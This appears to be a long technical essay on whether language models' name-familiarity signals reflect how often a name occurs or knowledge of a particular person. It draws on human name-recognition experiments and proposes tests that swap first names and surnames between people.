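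How well fame predicts correct answers depends on how fame is measured. Across Li's Wikidata questions, the number of sitelinks had a correlation of 0.50 with the share of models that answered correctly. For Wikipedia pageviews the correlation was 0.77, though he had them for only 78 questions. Sitelinks added nothing to a statistical model that already included pageviews. Li suggests that sitelinks reflect how many languages cover an entity, while pageviews are closer to how much people write about it in English.

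For people, the correlation between pageviews and NameRank also depends on profession. In Li and Shi's data, it was 0.83 for actors and 0.86 for athletes, but only 0.11 for computer science faculty and 0.05 for lesser-known researchers. Two-thirds of the entities had no English Wikipedia article, so they had no pageviews.

Citations are an obvious alternative for researchers. In Li's sample of 345 computer scientists, citations and the h-index (which combines number of papers with how often they are cited) together explained about 35% of the variation in recognition. Researchers with at least 10,000 citations were familiar to only 59% of models on average, but Psaras, with 318 citations, was familiar to 69%. Li attributes this to his connection with IPFS, a widely used file-sharing system.

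Fame is the criterion most easily confounded with name frequency, because public attention produces text. Li and Shi checked this with 258 news events from 2021 to 2023. The number of pageviews in an event's first year explained 39% of the variation in how many models recognised it, and peak attention mattered much more than how long the attention lasted. They suggest that people write most of the documents naming an event during the peak. A researcher who uses pageviews to label people as known or unknown therefore partly labels them by how often their names appear in text.

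### Documents that contain the fact

Researchers can also estimate what a model had the opportunity to learn by counting relevant documents in its training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran an entity-linking program over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training data of several open models. For each question in a trivia set, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

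BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Kandpal and colleagues considered whether questions with few documents were harder. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on those questions, which is evidence against that explanation, although the people had the text in front of them and the models did not.

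They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those that had few. This is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge, but it doesn't separate the effect of seeing the fact from the effect of seeing the name, because removing every document that mentions both Dante and Florence also removes many mentions of Dante.

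They also counted documents that mentioned the subject, whether or not the answer appeared, and this count correlated with accuracy too. But the correlation disappeared among questions whose subject and answer occurred together fewer than five times. Accuracy on these questions is low, which leaves less room for any correlation, but the result suggests that a model needs training text that mentions the name together with the fact. Merullo and colleagues' later finding about subject–answer counts in OLMo's training data is consistent with this.

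Document counts have practical problems as a criterion for knowing the person. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the matched documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. More fundamentally, the counts describe the training text rather than what each model learned from it. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

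### People who are hard to classify

Suppose a researcher's name appears thousands of times, but only in the author lists of papers by very large teams. Its full-string frequency is high, but a model could learn almost nothing about her from that text.

The nearest evidence comes from Li and Shi, who asked about people credited on the GPT-5 system card and the DeepSeek-V3 technical report, which OpenAI and DeepSeek published about their models. The two groups had average NameRanks of 0.09 and 0.10. For the GPT-5 group, models trained after the card appeared did no better than models trained before it (0.04 and 0.05). For the DeepSeek group, recognition rose from 0.01 in models trained before the report to 0.12 in models trained after it. But between the same two sets of models, recognition of established researchers and public figures rose by 0.35, because newer models recognise more people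 in general.

This is weaker evidence about frequent names than it looks, because Li and Shi didn't count how often the authors' names occur, and the names may be rare. The question also gave the GPT-5 authors' role, so models got no credit for knowing the one fact an author list does provide. A model that had learned only that fact would still know something about the person, though very little.

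Someone's name may appear in only a few documents that are each full of facts, such as an obituary and an entry in a biographical dictionary. If the model can repeat those facts, it knows the person, however rare the name. Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that this happens, since BLOOM correctly answered a quarter of the questions that had only about ten relevant documents, though some of those answers may have been guesses. Little-cited researchers like Psaras may not be examples, because Li's explanation for them is that many documents about their software mention them.

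The Karpathy example is harder to classify because Claude 3.5 Haiku's known-entity features were active, but the model named a paper he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, and it declined to name one. Its unknown-name features were active, and none of the known-answer features they had identified were. When they activated the known-answer features artificially, the model made up an answer for Batson too.

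The model doesn't know Karpathy if the test is this question alone. It might well know him by NameRank's criterion, since 31 of the 36 models tested produced a specific fact about him (a score of 0.86), though Claude 3.5 Haiku wasn't tested. It seems most natural to say the model knows the person but lacks the fact, so "knows Karpathy" and "can name a paper by Karpathy" need separate labels. Researchers have also reported a gap between familiarity and correct answers in Polish models.

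Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on who the question is about. Comparing Karpathy with Batson doesn't separate frequency from knowledge, because Karpathy's name presumably appears more often and the model presumably also knows more about him.

### The objection from unique names

One could object that the distinction between name and person is meaningless, at least for people with unique names. Practically every occurrence of "Arnold Schwarzenegger" refers to the same man, so counting the string amounts to counting mentions of him, and the model learned what it knows about him from those mentions. It would then seem pointless to ask whether a signal reflects the frequency of his name or knowledge of him.

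The objection fails for shared names because many mentions of the name are about other people. Li found that, after controlling for citations, models recognised researchers with common East Asian names 22.6% of the time and those with uniquely spelled names 44.6% of the time. He gives a similar explanation for why only 57% of models recognised Eric Mitchell, who led the work on a well-known training method. Most web results for Mitchell's name are about a film director and other unrelated people.

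The size of the difference is uncertain because citation databases also confuse namesakes. Li found that some researchers who seemed famous but went unrecognised had been credited with other people's papers. If that happens more to people with common names, they look more cited than they are, and controlling for citations exaggerates the effect of the name.

When a name is unique, the number of times it appears equals the number of times the person is mentioned, apart from nicknames and aliases. But frequent mentions don't guarantee knowledge of the person, because a mention need not contain a fact. If two people with unique names were each mentioned 1,000 times, one in conference attendance lists and the other in newspaper profiles, a signal that depended only on the name's frequency would be equally strong for both, but the model could answer questions about only the second. Kandpal and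 colleagues' questions whose subject and answer appear together in few documents are real examples, as are Li's famous bridges, whose names models know much better than their opening years.

The objector could reply by counting only the mentions that contain facts. Li concludes that what a model knows depends on "effective mention frequency", the number of training documents that state a particular fact and attach it to the right name. He infers this number from the pattern of results rather than measuring it. Even if he is right, it differs from how often the name appears. A signal that followed it would reflect what the model had a chance to learn about the person, so it would be much closer to a signal of knowledge than to one of name frequency.

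The objection matters somewhat in practice. Someone like Schwarzenegger is mentioned very often, and those mentions contain many facts about him, so his case can't show whether a familiarity signal tracks mentions or facts. Among people with unique names, the useful cases are those whose mentions contain unusually many or few facts, and counting name occurrences alone won't find them.

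## Rival accounts of the signal, and an experiment on people that crossed fame with surname frequency

There are four main accounts of what a familiarity signal might be tracking when it is high for Michael Jordan and low for Michael Batkin.

If the component-frequency account is right, the signal should be high for any name whose two parts are each common in the training text, even if nobody has that name.

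On the full-string account, the familiarity signal depends on how often the complete name occurs. A learned pairing of first name and surname is a version of this account, because the model can pick up that frequency by learning that "Jordan" often follows "Michael", without storing a count. The pairing could be strong even for a name that appears only in author lists.

The third account is that the signal depends on knowledge of one particular person with the name. Li and Shi's NameRank criterion, which excludes lucky guesses and facts about namesakes, fits this account well.

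The last account is a mixture of the others, which one can write as

$$s = w_1 C + w_2 F + w_3 K$$

where $s$ is the signal, $C$ is the component frequency of the two parts taken together, $F$ is the full-string frequency, $K$ is the model's knowledge of one bearer, and the weights $w$ say how much each contributes. The other accounts are the special cases in which only one weight is above zero. The interpretation in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* is a mixture: mostly familiarity, plus a "measurable lexical residue" that comes from the form of the names.

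Researchers don't always keep these accounts apart. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), for example, treats an entity as more familiar to a model if it occurs more often in the training data. The paper measures this by counting how often an entity and the answer to a question about it occur within 50 words of each other in the training text of the Pythia models. The upper limit on how far text in the prompt could sway the model's answer fell as this count rose. Because the count covers entities together with answers, rather than names alone, the result doesn't favour a frequency account over a knowledge account.

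### What each account predicts

The table gives the expected strength of the signal for five kinds of name. "Arnold Jordan" combines Arnold Schwarzenegger's first name with Michael Jordan's surname.

| Name | Component frequency | Full-string frequency | Knowledge of one bearer | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous person, common name (Will Smith) | High | High | High | High |
| Famous person, rare name (Arnold Schwarzenegger) | Medium | High | High | Fairly high |
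| Common name, no known bearer (Wilson Brown) | High | Low to medium, depending on how many people have the name | Low | Medium |
| Recombined name (Arnold Jordan) | High | Low | Low | Low to medium |
| Rare unknown name (Edric Vantorrel) | Low | Low | Low | Low |

As in the earlier grid, the top and bottom rows don't distinguish between the accounts. Ferrando and colleagues give more example sentences of this kind, about Honda, the Galapagos Islands and an invented plant called Glibberthorn.

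Recombined names separate component frequency well from the other two simple accounts, but they can't separate full-string frequency from knowledge, because a recombined name is normally low on both. Separating those two requires a full name that occurs often even though the model has no information about anyone with that name, and "Wilson Brown" may not occur often enough. The "medium" for Schwarzenegger is also uncertain, because newspapers may have printed his surname more often than many ordinary surnames.

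The mixture account is hard to refute because some set of weights will fit most results. More useful questions are how large each weight is and whether the weights are the same in every layer.

### Familiar names and frequent names

People also read celebrities' names more often than other names, so name frequency and knowledge of the person are hard to separate in them too. Valentine, Bredart and colleagues (1991) tried to separate the two in *What's in a name?*.

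They call a name familiar if it belongs to a particular individual whom the reader has heard of, and frequent if many people share it. "Moore" is frequent because it could refer to Roger Moore the actor, Patrick Moore the astronomer, Dudley Moore or many others. "Roger Moore" is familiar because readers have heard of the actor. How often a reader comes across a name depends on both how many people have it and how well known they are.

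Their "frequency" is therefore the same as name commonness in the previous sections, but for the surname alone. From here on, a surname is "common" if many people have it and "rare" if few do.

Valentine and colleagues explain name reading with a model adapted from research on words and faces. It has these stages:

1. Word recognition units respond to the written letters. A reader has one for every word or name they have met before, so all the Moores share a single unit.
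2. Name recognition units respond to individuals. A reader has one for every person whose name they know, and "Moore" partly activates the units for Roger, Patrick and Dudley.
3. An active name recognition unit gives access to facts about that person, such as that Roger Moore played James Bond.

A separate route leads directly from word recognition to pronunciation, so a reader can say "Moore" aloud without working out which Moore it is.

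The model implies that a common surname should help in some tasks and hinder in others. People recognise a word faster if they have seen it often, so a common surname should be quick to read. But a common surname also activates many name recognition units, which should make it harder to single out the right one.

Hanley, Smith and Hadfield describe a later revision in which name recognition units only pass activity on to a node for the person and no longer signal that a name is familiar. Biographical facts are stored separately, and the reader reaches them through that node. This makes it easier to explain how someone could find a name familiar but be unable to say who the person is.

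### Forty names, ten in each cell

The main experiments used 40 British names, each shown as an initial and a surname:

| | Common surname | Rare surname |
|---|---|---|
| **Famous** | M. Jackson | M. Jagger |
| **Unknown** | R. Morgan | H. Otway |

Each cell had ten names. Valentine and colleagues took surname frequency from the Cambridge telephone directory. Common surnames had to make up at least one entry in 5,000, and rare ones at most one in 50,000. Common surnames averaged about 128 entries per 100,000 and rare ones about 1.3, roughly a hundredfold difference. Twenty students who took no further part rated how familiar each name was on a scale from 1 to 7. Famous names averaged about 6.2 and unknown ones about 1.4, with little difference between common and rare surnames. The surnames in the four cells were also similar in length.

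The experiment fully crossed fame with surname frequency, which studies of language models usually don't do, but it didn't balance every other factor. British students in about 1990 had surely seen "Jagger" in print far more often than "Otway", although both surnames were rare in the directory.

### The effect of a common surname changes direction

In one experiment, 24 Cambridge students read the surnames aloud as fast as they could. They were faster with common surnames, whether the name was famous or not. They were also faster with famous names, but only if the surname was rare. Differences in exposure could explain this, because fame increases the number of times people read "Jagger" by a much larger proportion than it does for "Jackson".

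Valentine and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people read "Jack Nicholson" and "Dean Martin" aloud faster than the rearranged "Dean Nicholson" and "Jack Martin". The pairing evidently matters even when the task doesn't require knowing who anyone is. Valentine and colleagues suggest that the first name may prime the surname, and that ordinary words that often occur together could show a similar effect. If that is right, an advantage for real pairings over recombined ones doesn't by itself show knowledge of a person.

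Another 24 students decided whether each name was British or Belgian, with 40 Belgian names mixed in. Spelling alone is enough to decide this, and a feeling of having seen the surname before also helps. On this task, the students responded more slowly to unknown names with rare surnames, like H. Otway, than to the other three groups, which didn't differ reliably.

The result was different when a third group of 24 decided whether each name belonged to somebody familiar to them. Common surnames now slowed the students down. They took longer to accept M. Jackson than M. Jagger, and longer to reject R. Morgan than H. Otway. The average times for the famous names show the change:

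| Decision about a famous name | Common surname | Rare surname |
|---|---|---|
| British or Belgian? | 694 ms | 746 ms |
| A familiar person? | 789 ms | 748 ms |

People answered 52 ms faster for common surnames in the first task and 41 ms slower in the second. The 52 ms difference narrowly missed statistical significance (the test required about 55 ms), and the two tasks had different participants. The reversal is clearer between the familiarity decision and reading aloud, where common surnames had a significant advantage for both famous and unknown names.

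### Full names, and a task that requires identification

If common surnames cause delays because they are ambiguous, a less ambiguous name should reduce the delay. Valentine and colleagues tested this with 32 French-speaking Belgian students and a new set of 40 names. They took surname frequencies from the Liège directory. Half the students saw initials and surnames, and the other half saw full names. The unknown names paired the celebrities' first names with other real surnames.

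With initials, the students again took longer to accept famous people with common surnames. With full names, this difference disappeared, as the model predicts. But common surnames still slowed the rejection of unknown names, which took 1,045 ms on average when the surname was common and 922 ms when it wasn't. This delay didn't differ reliably between initials and full names. Valentine and colleagues suggest that an unknown name doesn't strongly activate any one unit, so the weak activity of many units for people with the same surname is enough to cause doubt.

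They then considered a rival explanation that is close to the question about language models. Readers making a familiarity decision might not identify anybody and might just respond to the overall level of a "familiarity signal" (the paper uses the same term) that isn't specific to any individual. In that case, they argue, common names should have an advantage, as in the nationality and reading tasks.

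The last experiment used a task that nobody can do without identifying the person. Twelve Belgian students saw 16 of the famous names, as initials and surnames, and decided whether each was a politician or a television personality. They were slower with common surnames, the same direction as in the familiarity decisions.

Only the slow acceptance of famous names with common surnames counts against a general familiarity signal. If readers relied on such a signal, unknown names with common surnames would seem more familiar than those with rare ones, and so would be harder to reject. Identification predicts the same difficulty, so the slow rejections in both familiarity experiments fit either explanation. The politician task confirms that common surnames slow identification, but it can't show that people identify anyone when they only have to say whether a name is familiar.

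### Which effects hold across names

Experiments of this kind allow two statistical tests. An analysis by participants tests whether the effect would probably recur with other people reading the same names, while an analysis by items tests whether it would recur with other names of the same kinds. With ten names per cell, one or two odd names could create an effect in every participant, and only the analysis by items would reveal the problem.

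All the effects below were significant by participants. The results by items were less consistent:

| Effect | Result by items |
|---|---|
| Nationality: unknown names with rare surnames are slowest | Holds (p < 0.05) |
| Reading aloud: common surnames are faster | Holds (p < 0.05) |
| Reading aloud: fame helps only with rare surnames | Fails |
| Familiarity decision, British names: common surnames are slower | Just misses (p = 0.06) |
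| Familiarity decision, Belgian famous names: common surnames are slower with initials but not full names | Misses (p < 0.08) |
| Familiarity decision, Belgian unknown names: common surnames are slower to reject | Holds (p < 0.001) |
| Politician or television personality: common surnames are slower | Holds (p < 0.001) |

(The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. The usual limit is 0.05.)

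Valentine and colleagues attribute the results that narrowly missed significance to low statistical power, which is reasonable with so few names. Still, these weak results are a problem because they concern familiarity decisions about famous people, which were supposed to rule out a general familiarity signal. The broader finding that, across names, common surnames help people read aloud but hinder them in picking out an individual is better supported.

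### Familiarity without knowledge of anyone

There is direct evidence that people sometimes rely on a general signal. In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized* (Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley, 1989), 64 students read a list of famous and non-famous names aloud, and later judged which names in a longer list were famous. They called non-famous names such as Sebastian Weisdorf famous about 13% of the time if they hadn't read them earlier and 25% of the time if they had, though they had learned nothing about these people in between. Doing a second task while reading made the students much worse at remembering which names they had read, but it didn't reduce how often they mistook those non-famous names for famous ones.

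The conditions encouraged this mistake. Jacoby and colleagues chose celebrities whom 60–70% of students could recognise as famous but whose achievements most students couldn't specify. They also told participants that they wouldn't have to say what anyone had done. The British celebrities in *What's in a name?* were better known. Readers may identify a person when they can and otherwise judge by how familiar the name seems. If so, Valentine and colleagues and Jacoby and colleagues could both be right about their own materials.

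In terms of the four accounts, false fame is an effect of exposure to a string. It doesn't show whether the effect comes from the whole name or its parts, since anyone who reads "Sebastian Weisdorf" has also read "Weisdorf".

Later experiments crossed fame and name frequency again, but tested memory for a list of names. Stenberg, Hellman and Johansson (2008), in *The memorability of names and the divergent effects of prior experience*, measured fame by hits on media websites and frequency by hits in a national telephone directory. Participants studied some names and then picked them out from new ones. Fame improved their accuracy, and name frequency reduced it. Hellman (2013), in *Prior Knowledge and Recognition Memory*, reports that common names lowered the rate of correct recognitions and raised the rate of false ones.

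In a follow-up, *Familiarity or conceptual priming* (2009), Stenberg, Hellman and colleagues recorded voltage changes at the scalp during the memory test. According to the abstract, name frequency affected only an early component at the front of the head, and fame affected only a later one further back. In his own summary, Hellman makes the slightly weaker claim that fame contributed more to the later component than frequency did.

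Stenberg and colleagues took the early component as a marker of familiarity. Lucas, Voss and Paller dispute this in *Familiarity or Conceptual Priming?*, noting that the component appeared only for rare names, although participants also found common names highly familiar. They think it may instead reflect easier processing of meaning after a repetition, and that the study's measures of such processing were too insensitive to rule this out. They don't dispute that frequency and fame affected the component differently. So even a brain signal that differs between common and rare names needn't measure familiarity, which is some reason for caution about naming a latent after the groups it separates.

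### Applying this to language models

Extending these findings from human readers to language models relies on analogy. A model has no reaction time of this kind, because every token passes through the same layers however easy the name is. A model also need not have a separate unit for each person, though Claude 3.5 Haiku has features specific to Michael Jordan that look somewhat like a name recognition unit. Valentine and colleagues themselves say that their data are compatible with parallel distributed processing, in which many units together represent each item.

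The analogy has some merit because a common surname could plausibly make it easier for a model's early layers to gather the parts of a name, but harder for later layers to retrieve facts about the person.

If so, the effect of frequency may be positive at some layers and negative at others. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that among equally well-known people a probe's score is 0.3 higher for common surnames at layer 5 and 0.3 lower at layer 20. A researcher who averaged the two layers would find no effect and might conclude that the signal is independent of frequency. A researcher who looked only at layer 20 would find a negative effect and might take it as evidence against the frequency accounts, even though frequency matters at both layers. It is safer to estimate the effect separately at each layer and allow it to be negative.

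The prediction table assumes that a signal of knowledge would be equally high for Will Smith and Arnold Schwarzenegger. If information about people who share a name competes inside the model, the signal could be lower for Will Smith even though the model has learned plenty about him. Li's finding that models recognise researchers with common names less often is consistent with this, although those models may have learned less about each researcher.

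To check for competition, a researcher could adapt the experiment with initials, comparing the signal for "M. Jackson" with that for "M. Jagger", then "Michael Jackson" with "Mick Jagger". If the common surname's disadvantage shrank when the model saw the full first name, that would suggest ambiguity between people. The test would be confounded, though, because the full names are also much more frequent strings than the versions with initials.

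The distinction between participants and items matters more for models than for people. A model with fixed weights is like a single participant. It produces essentially the same activations every time it reads the same name, so running it again adds no evidence. Whether a result generalises therefore depends almost entirely on how many names the researcher tests. In the experiment on people, ten names per cell were too few for several of the effects.

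## Recombined real first and last names

In one experiment, people read "Jack Nicholson" and "Dean Martin" faster than "Dean Nicholson" and "Jack Martin", which separated the effect of a full name from the effect of its parts. Researchers can use the same method with a language model by swapping the surnames of two people it can identify. The swapped names contain the same first names and surnames as the real ones, paired differently.

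### The interaction contrast

Let $s$ be the familiarity signal's value for a name. The interaction contrast is the total for the two real names minus the total for the two swapped ones:

$$I = s(AB) + s(CD) - s(AD) - s(CB)$$

Suppose the signal only adds a part for the first name to a part for the surname, so that $s(XY) = k + f(X) + g(Y)$. Here $k$ is a constant, and $f$ and $g$ could be anything, such as the log of how often each word occurs. Then

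$$I = [f(A) + g(B)] + [f(C) + g(D)] - [f(A) + g(D)] - [f(C) + g(B)] = 0$$

The constants cancel, and so does everything else, because each part appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The table gives two sets of invented scores. In the first, "Michael" contributes 3, "Tim" 2, "Jordan" 4 and "Duncan" 3.

| Name | Additive signal | Signal that responds to the pairing |
|---|---|---|
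| Michael Jordan | 7 | 9 |
| Tim Duncan | 5 | 7 |
| Michael Duncan | 6 | 5 |
| Tim Jordan | 6 | 4 |
| **Interaction contrast** | **0** | **7** |

All four names are necessary. With the additive signal, Michael Jordan scores higher than Michael Duncan, which could look like recognition of a famous person, but Tim Duncan scores lower than Tim Jordan by the same amount.

A contrast of 7 rules out a signal that only adds up the frequencies of the first and last names. The signal could still depend on how often the full name appears, since the real pairings are also the ones that newspapers print. In the mixture account, the additive contribution of the separate names cancels out of the contrast, leaving the combined effect of full-name frequency and knowledge of the person.

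A signal could also depend on component frequency without being a sum. If it multiplied the two parts, the contrast would be

$$I = [f(A) - f(C)]\,[g(B) - g(D)]$$

This is positive whenever the person with the more frequent first name also has the more frequent surname. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing two people whose first names are equally frequent. Any signal that depended only on component frequencies would then be the same for A B and C B, and the same for C D and A D, so the contrast would be zero whatever the formula. Michael and David, both among the most common American first names, would be a better pair than Michael and Tim. Matching the surnames rather than the first names works equally well.

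### Reading the score before any threshold

Turning the score into a yes or no can easily distort the contrast. The scores in the table are additive, but if a name counts as "recognised" when it scores above 6.5, only Michael Jordan passes, and the contrast is $1 + 0 - 0 - 0 = 1$. With a threshold of 5.5, every name except Tim Duncan passes, and the contrast is $1 + 0 - 1 - 1 = -1$.

A sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that converts a probe's weighted sum into a probability, has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose the weighted sums are 1 and −3 for the real names and −1 for each swapped name, so the contrast is zero. The sigmoid converts them to probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.05 for the real names and 0.27 for each swapped name, which gives a contrast of 0.24.

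This matters for the latents in Gemma because the sparse autoencoders that Ferrando and colleagues used set each latent to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold, and their separation score depends only on whether the latent is above zero. Comparing how often a latent is active on real and swapped names could therefore show an interaction even when the underlying signal is purely additive. It would be safer to record the weighted sum that feeds the latent, before the threshold is applied. For a probe, the equivalent is the weighted sum before the sigmoid.

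That doesn't remove the curves and thresholds inside the model, many of which have been applied by layer 13. Almost any four names will therefore have a contrast that isn't exactly zero in the hidden state there, even if the model has learned nothing about anyone with those names. But there is no general reason for these effects to favour real pairings, so the evidence to look for is a contrast that is positive on average over many pairs of people, preferably with matched first names.

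Forty people form 780 pairs, each with its own contrast, but each person appears in 39 of them. One unusual name could therefore affect 39 contrasts, so treating all 780 as independent can make the result look more precise than it is. The margin of error should be based on the number of people.

### How a model can respond to a pairing

*Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains part of how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team used athletes whose first name and surname are one token each. For these names, they could reduce the relevant part of the model to the MLPs (the parts of each layer that update each token separately) in layers 2 to 6. This reduced model identified the sport correctly for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

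The five MLP layers take as input a sum of two vectors at the surname's position. One represents the surname and comes from the token's initial embedding and the first MLP. The other represents the first name, which attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy from the previous token. The five layers turn this sum into a representation of baseball, basketball or American football.

Because the input is a sum, its interaction contrast is exactly zero, which limits what a single neuron can do with it. Suppose a "basketball neuron" is active when a weighted sum of the input exceeds some threshold. If it is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also be active for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The weighted sums for the two swapped names add up to the same total as those for the two real names, so they can't both be below the threshold.

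A neuron can avoid this by responding to one pairing only. Let $m$ be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let $j$ be 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. The neuron could compute

$$\max(0,\; m + j - 1)$$

which is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for every other name. This is a logical AND. A model with one such neuron per athlete would need a great many neurons, so the team tested a version in which each neuron handles several athletes. They rejected it, partly because the layers turned out to depend heavily on each other's results.

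One of their tests used a form of the interaction contrast that they call non-linear excess. They compared a neuron's activation on Michael Jordan with its average activations on other people called Jordan, other people called Michael, and people called neither. An additive neuron gets 0, an AND gets 1 and an OR gets −1. Among neurons that directly influenced the choice of sport, the neuron's own activation function typically accounted for only about 23% of the excess, and earlier layers had already computed the rest. The team are hesitant to rely on this result because it is a difference of differences of differences and involved many subjective choices.

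They also considered a two-stage account called "hash and lookup", in which the first layers scramble the sum so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles Michael Smith, and later layers look up the result. They point out that even an MLP with random weights should be decent at scrambling. That supports the earlier caution about individual contrasts, since scrambling affects names nobody has as much as famous ones. When they swapped surnames among athletes, the outputs of most of the MLP layers were 60–70% of the way from perfectly additive to no additive structure. This figure measures how much the pairing matters and doesn't show whether real pairings get higher scores.

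Pure scrambling would treat known and unknown names alike. The team combined every single-token first name in their athlete data with every single-token surname, and compared the names of known athletes with the rest. The MLP output vectors were noticeably longer for known names, so the model isn't only scrambling. This difference was already present in layer 1, before the layers that identify the sport. Layer 1 also seemed to influence whether later attention heads extracted a sport at all, but not which sport.

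This is a familiarity signal, and the test is close to the one this section describes, but it isn't quite balanced. If 30 athletes are called Michael and one is called Kareem, Michael occurs 30 times as often as Kareem among the known names. Among the recombined names, the two occur about equally often, because each is paired with every surname. The known names therefore contain more of the common first names, and probably more of the common surnames too. A strict swap avoids this by using each first name and surname as often in the recombined names as in the known ones. Even then, the result couldn't separate knowledge of an athlete from repeated exposure to the full name.

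### Surnames that identify one person

The athletes' facts didn't depend on one neuron per person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, mostly different neurons mattered for each. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) describe a more concentrated pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. For each entity, they looked for the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active at the end of the name across different prompts about that entity. For 99% of 200 popular entities, this "entity cell" was in layers 0 to 5.

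The researchers tested the cells by reversing the sign of their activation. Reversing Barack Obama's cell, at three times its normal strength, reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123. The score for Donald Trump hardly changed. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test of this kind, although the effects were weaker and less consistent in the six other models studied.

Most misspelled or rephrased versions of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell. Yona and colleagues conclude that it represents his identity rather than a particular sequence of tokens. But "Obama" nearly identifies him by itself, so a cell that responded to the surname, even when misspelled, would pass the same test. Some of their other results suggest that the last word can determine which cell is found. Troy and Helen of Troy have the same cell, as do Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and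 the Empire of Japan. The shared cell passed the checks for Troy but not for Helen of Troy, so it may have little to do with the model's knowledge of her.

The names "Donald Obama" and "Barack Trump" would be a better test. If Obama's cell were just as active for "Donald Obama", it would be responding to the surname. This wouldn't necessarily make it a frequency signal, because the model might treat anyone named Obama as the former president.

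A contrast of zero is harder to interpret than a positive one. If the model treats Donald Obama and Barack Trump as misnamed presidents, all four names will score high and the contrast will be near zero, even though the signal depends on knowledge of two people. Surnames that many well-known people share, such as Jordan or Brown, are better for this test because the model needs the first name to tell which person is meant.

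### The made-up names in the original studies

The published examples for Gemma and Claude 3.5 Haiku each compare a known name with an unknown one, but they differ in what else changes:

| Unknown name | Known counterpart | What changes besides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Angry Men | 12 Angry Men | One common number replaces another |
| Wilson Brown | LeBron James | Both parts, though the new ones are common words |
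| Turquoise Submarine | Yellow Submarine | The first word becomes rarer |
| Michael Joordan | Michael Jordan | The surname becomes a rare string |
| Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan | The surname becomes rarer |

The first four pairs are from Ferrando and colleagues, whose unknown-entity latent was active on the left-hand names. They used the counterparts to illustrate the known-entity latent. Of the four, "20 Angry Men" is the best test of component frequency. It keeps two of the three words and replaces the other with one that is presumably about as frequent, so a latent that responded only to rare words should have stayed inactive.

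It is still only half of a swap. The latent might be more active after "20" than after "12" in any title, whether or not the film exists. To check, a researcher could add *20 Feet from Stardom*, a real documentary, and the non-existent "12 Feet from Stardom". If the latent were less active on both real titles than on their altered versions, the number alone couldn't explain the difference.

"Wilson Brown" also combines two common names, but Wilson is much more familiar as a surname than as a first name, so a latent sensitive to words in unusual positions might respond to it for that reason. Swapping the surnames of the basketball players Wilson Chandler and Jaylen Brown gives both "Wilson Brown" and "Jaylen Chandler". The two real names and two swapped names would form a complete set, as long as the model knows both players.

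"Michael Batkin" is the weakest of these names for this purpose. For an additive signal, the difference between Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin is just $g(\text{Jordan}) - g(\text{Batkin})$, so a signal that reflected only how common surnames are would pass the test.

Adding two more unknown names, Keith Jordan and Keith Batkin, would improve the comparison of Michael Jordan with Michael Batkin. If the familiarity signal for Keith Jordan exceeded that for Keith Batkin by as much as Michael Jordan's exceeds Michael Batkin's, the surname would explain the whole difference. This version needs only one famous person, so it is useful when few people familiar to a model have suitable names.

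When Lindsey and colleagues changed the features' activity, Claude 3.5 Haiku made up a sport. The choice of name doesn't undermine that result, which concerns how the features affect the answer, but it does matter for the separate question of what turns the features on.

### Look-alikes of famous names

Another way to make an unknown name is to alter the spelling of a known one. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,269 people with English Wikipedia articles, ranging from very famous to obscure. They replaced each part of a name with the most similarly spelled alternative from a large pool of Wikipedia names, keeping the first letter. Jodie Foster became Jolie Fuster, and Diana Ross became Dyana Rossi.

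They studied models that generate images from text and examined only the pictures, not the activations. Each model drew every name four times. Face-recognition software then measured how much the four faces differed and how closely their average resembled the average face for any other name. If a model has memorised Jodie Foster's face, it should draw much the same distinctive face each time. For Jolie Fuster, it has to make up faces, which should vary more and look more generic.

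A classifier that combined the two measures distinguished real names from look-alikes with an AUROC of 0.86 for SDXL-Base, an open image model. The AUROC was 0.95 for people with above-median Wikipedia pageviews and 0.76 for the rest. The three other models had overall AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79.

Look-alikes have the same problem as "Michael Batkin" because they change several things at once. "Idrus Elga" has rarer parts than "Idris Elba", the full name is rarer, and the person is unknown. Alper and colleagues generated 100 names by shuffling first names and surnames from the same pool, but they used these to check the look-alikes rather than to replace them. In SDXL-Base, faces for look-alikes varied slightly more than faces for shuffled names (0.58 against 0.55), and their average faces resembled other names' averages slightly less (0.54 against 0.56).

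The first difference supports using look-alikes to represent people the model hasn't memorised. Alper and colleagues say the second does too, but it seems to be evidence against it, since by their own reasoning an unmemorised name should produce a generic face that resembles the faces produced for other names. The second difference may only mean that an average of four more varied faces is less stable. Either way, the two groups of made-up names had different scores, so the measures probably depend a little on a name's parts or spelling.

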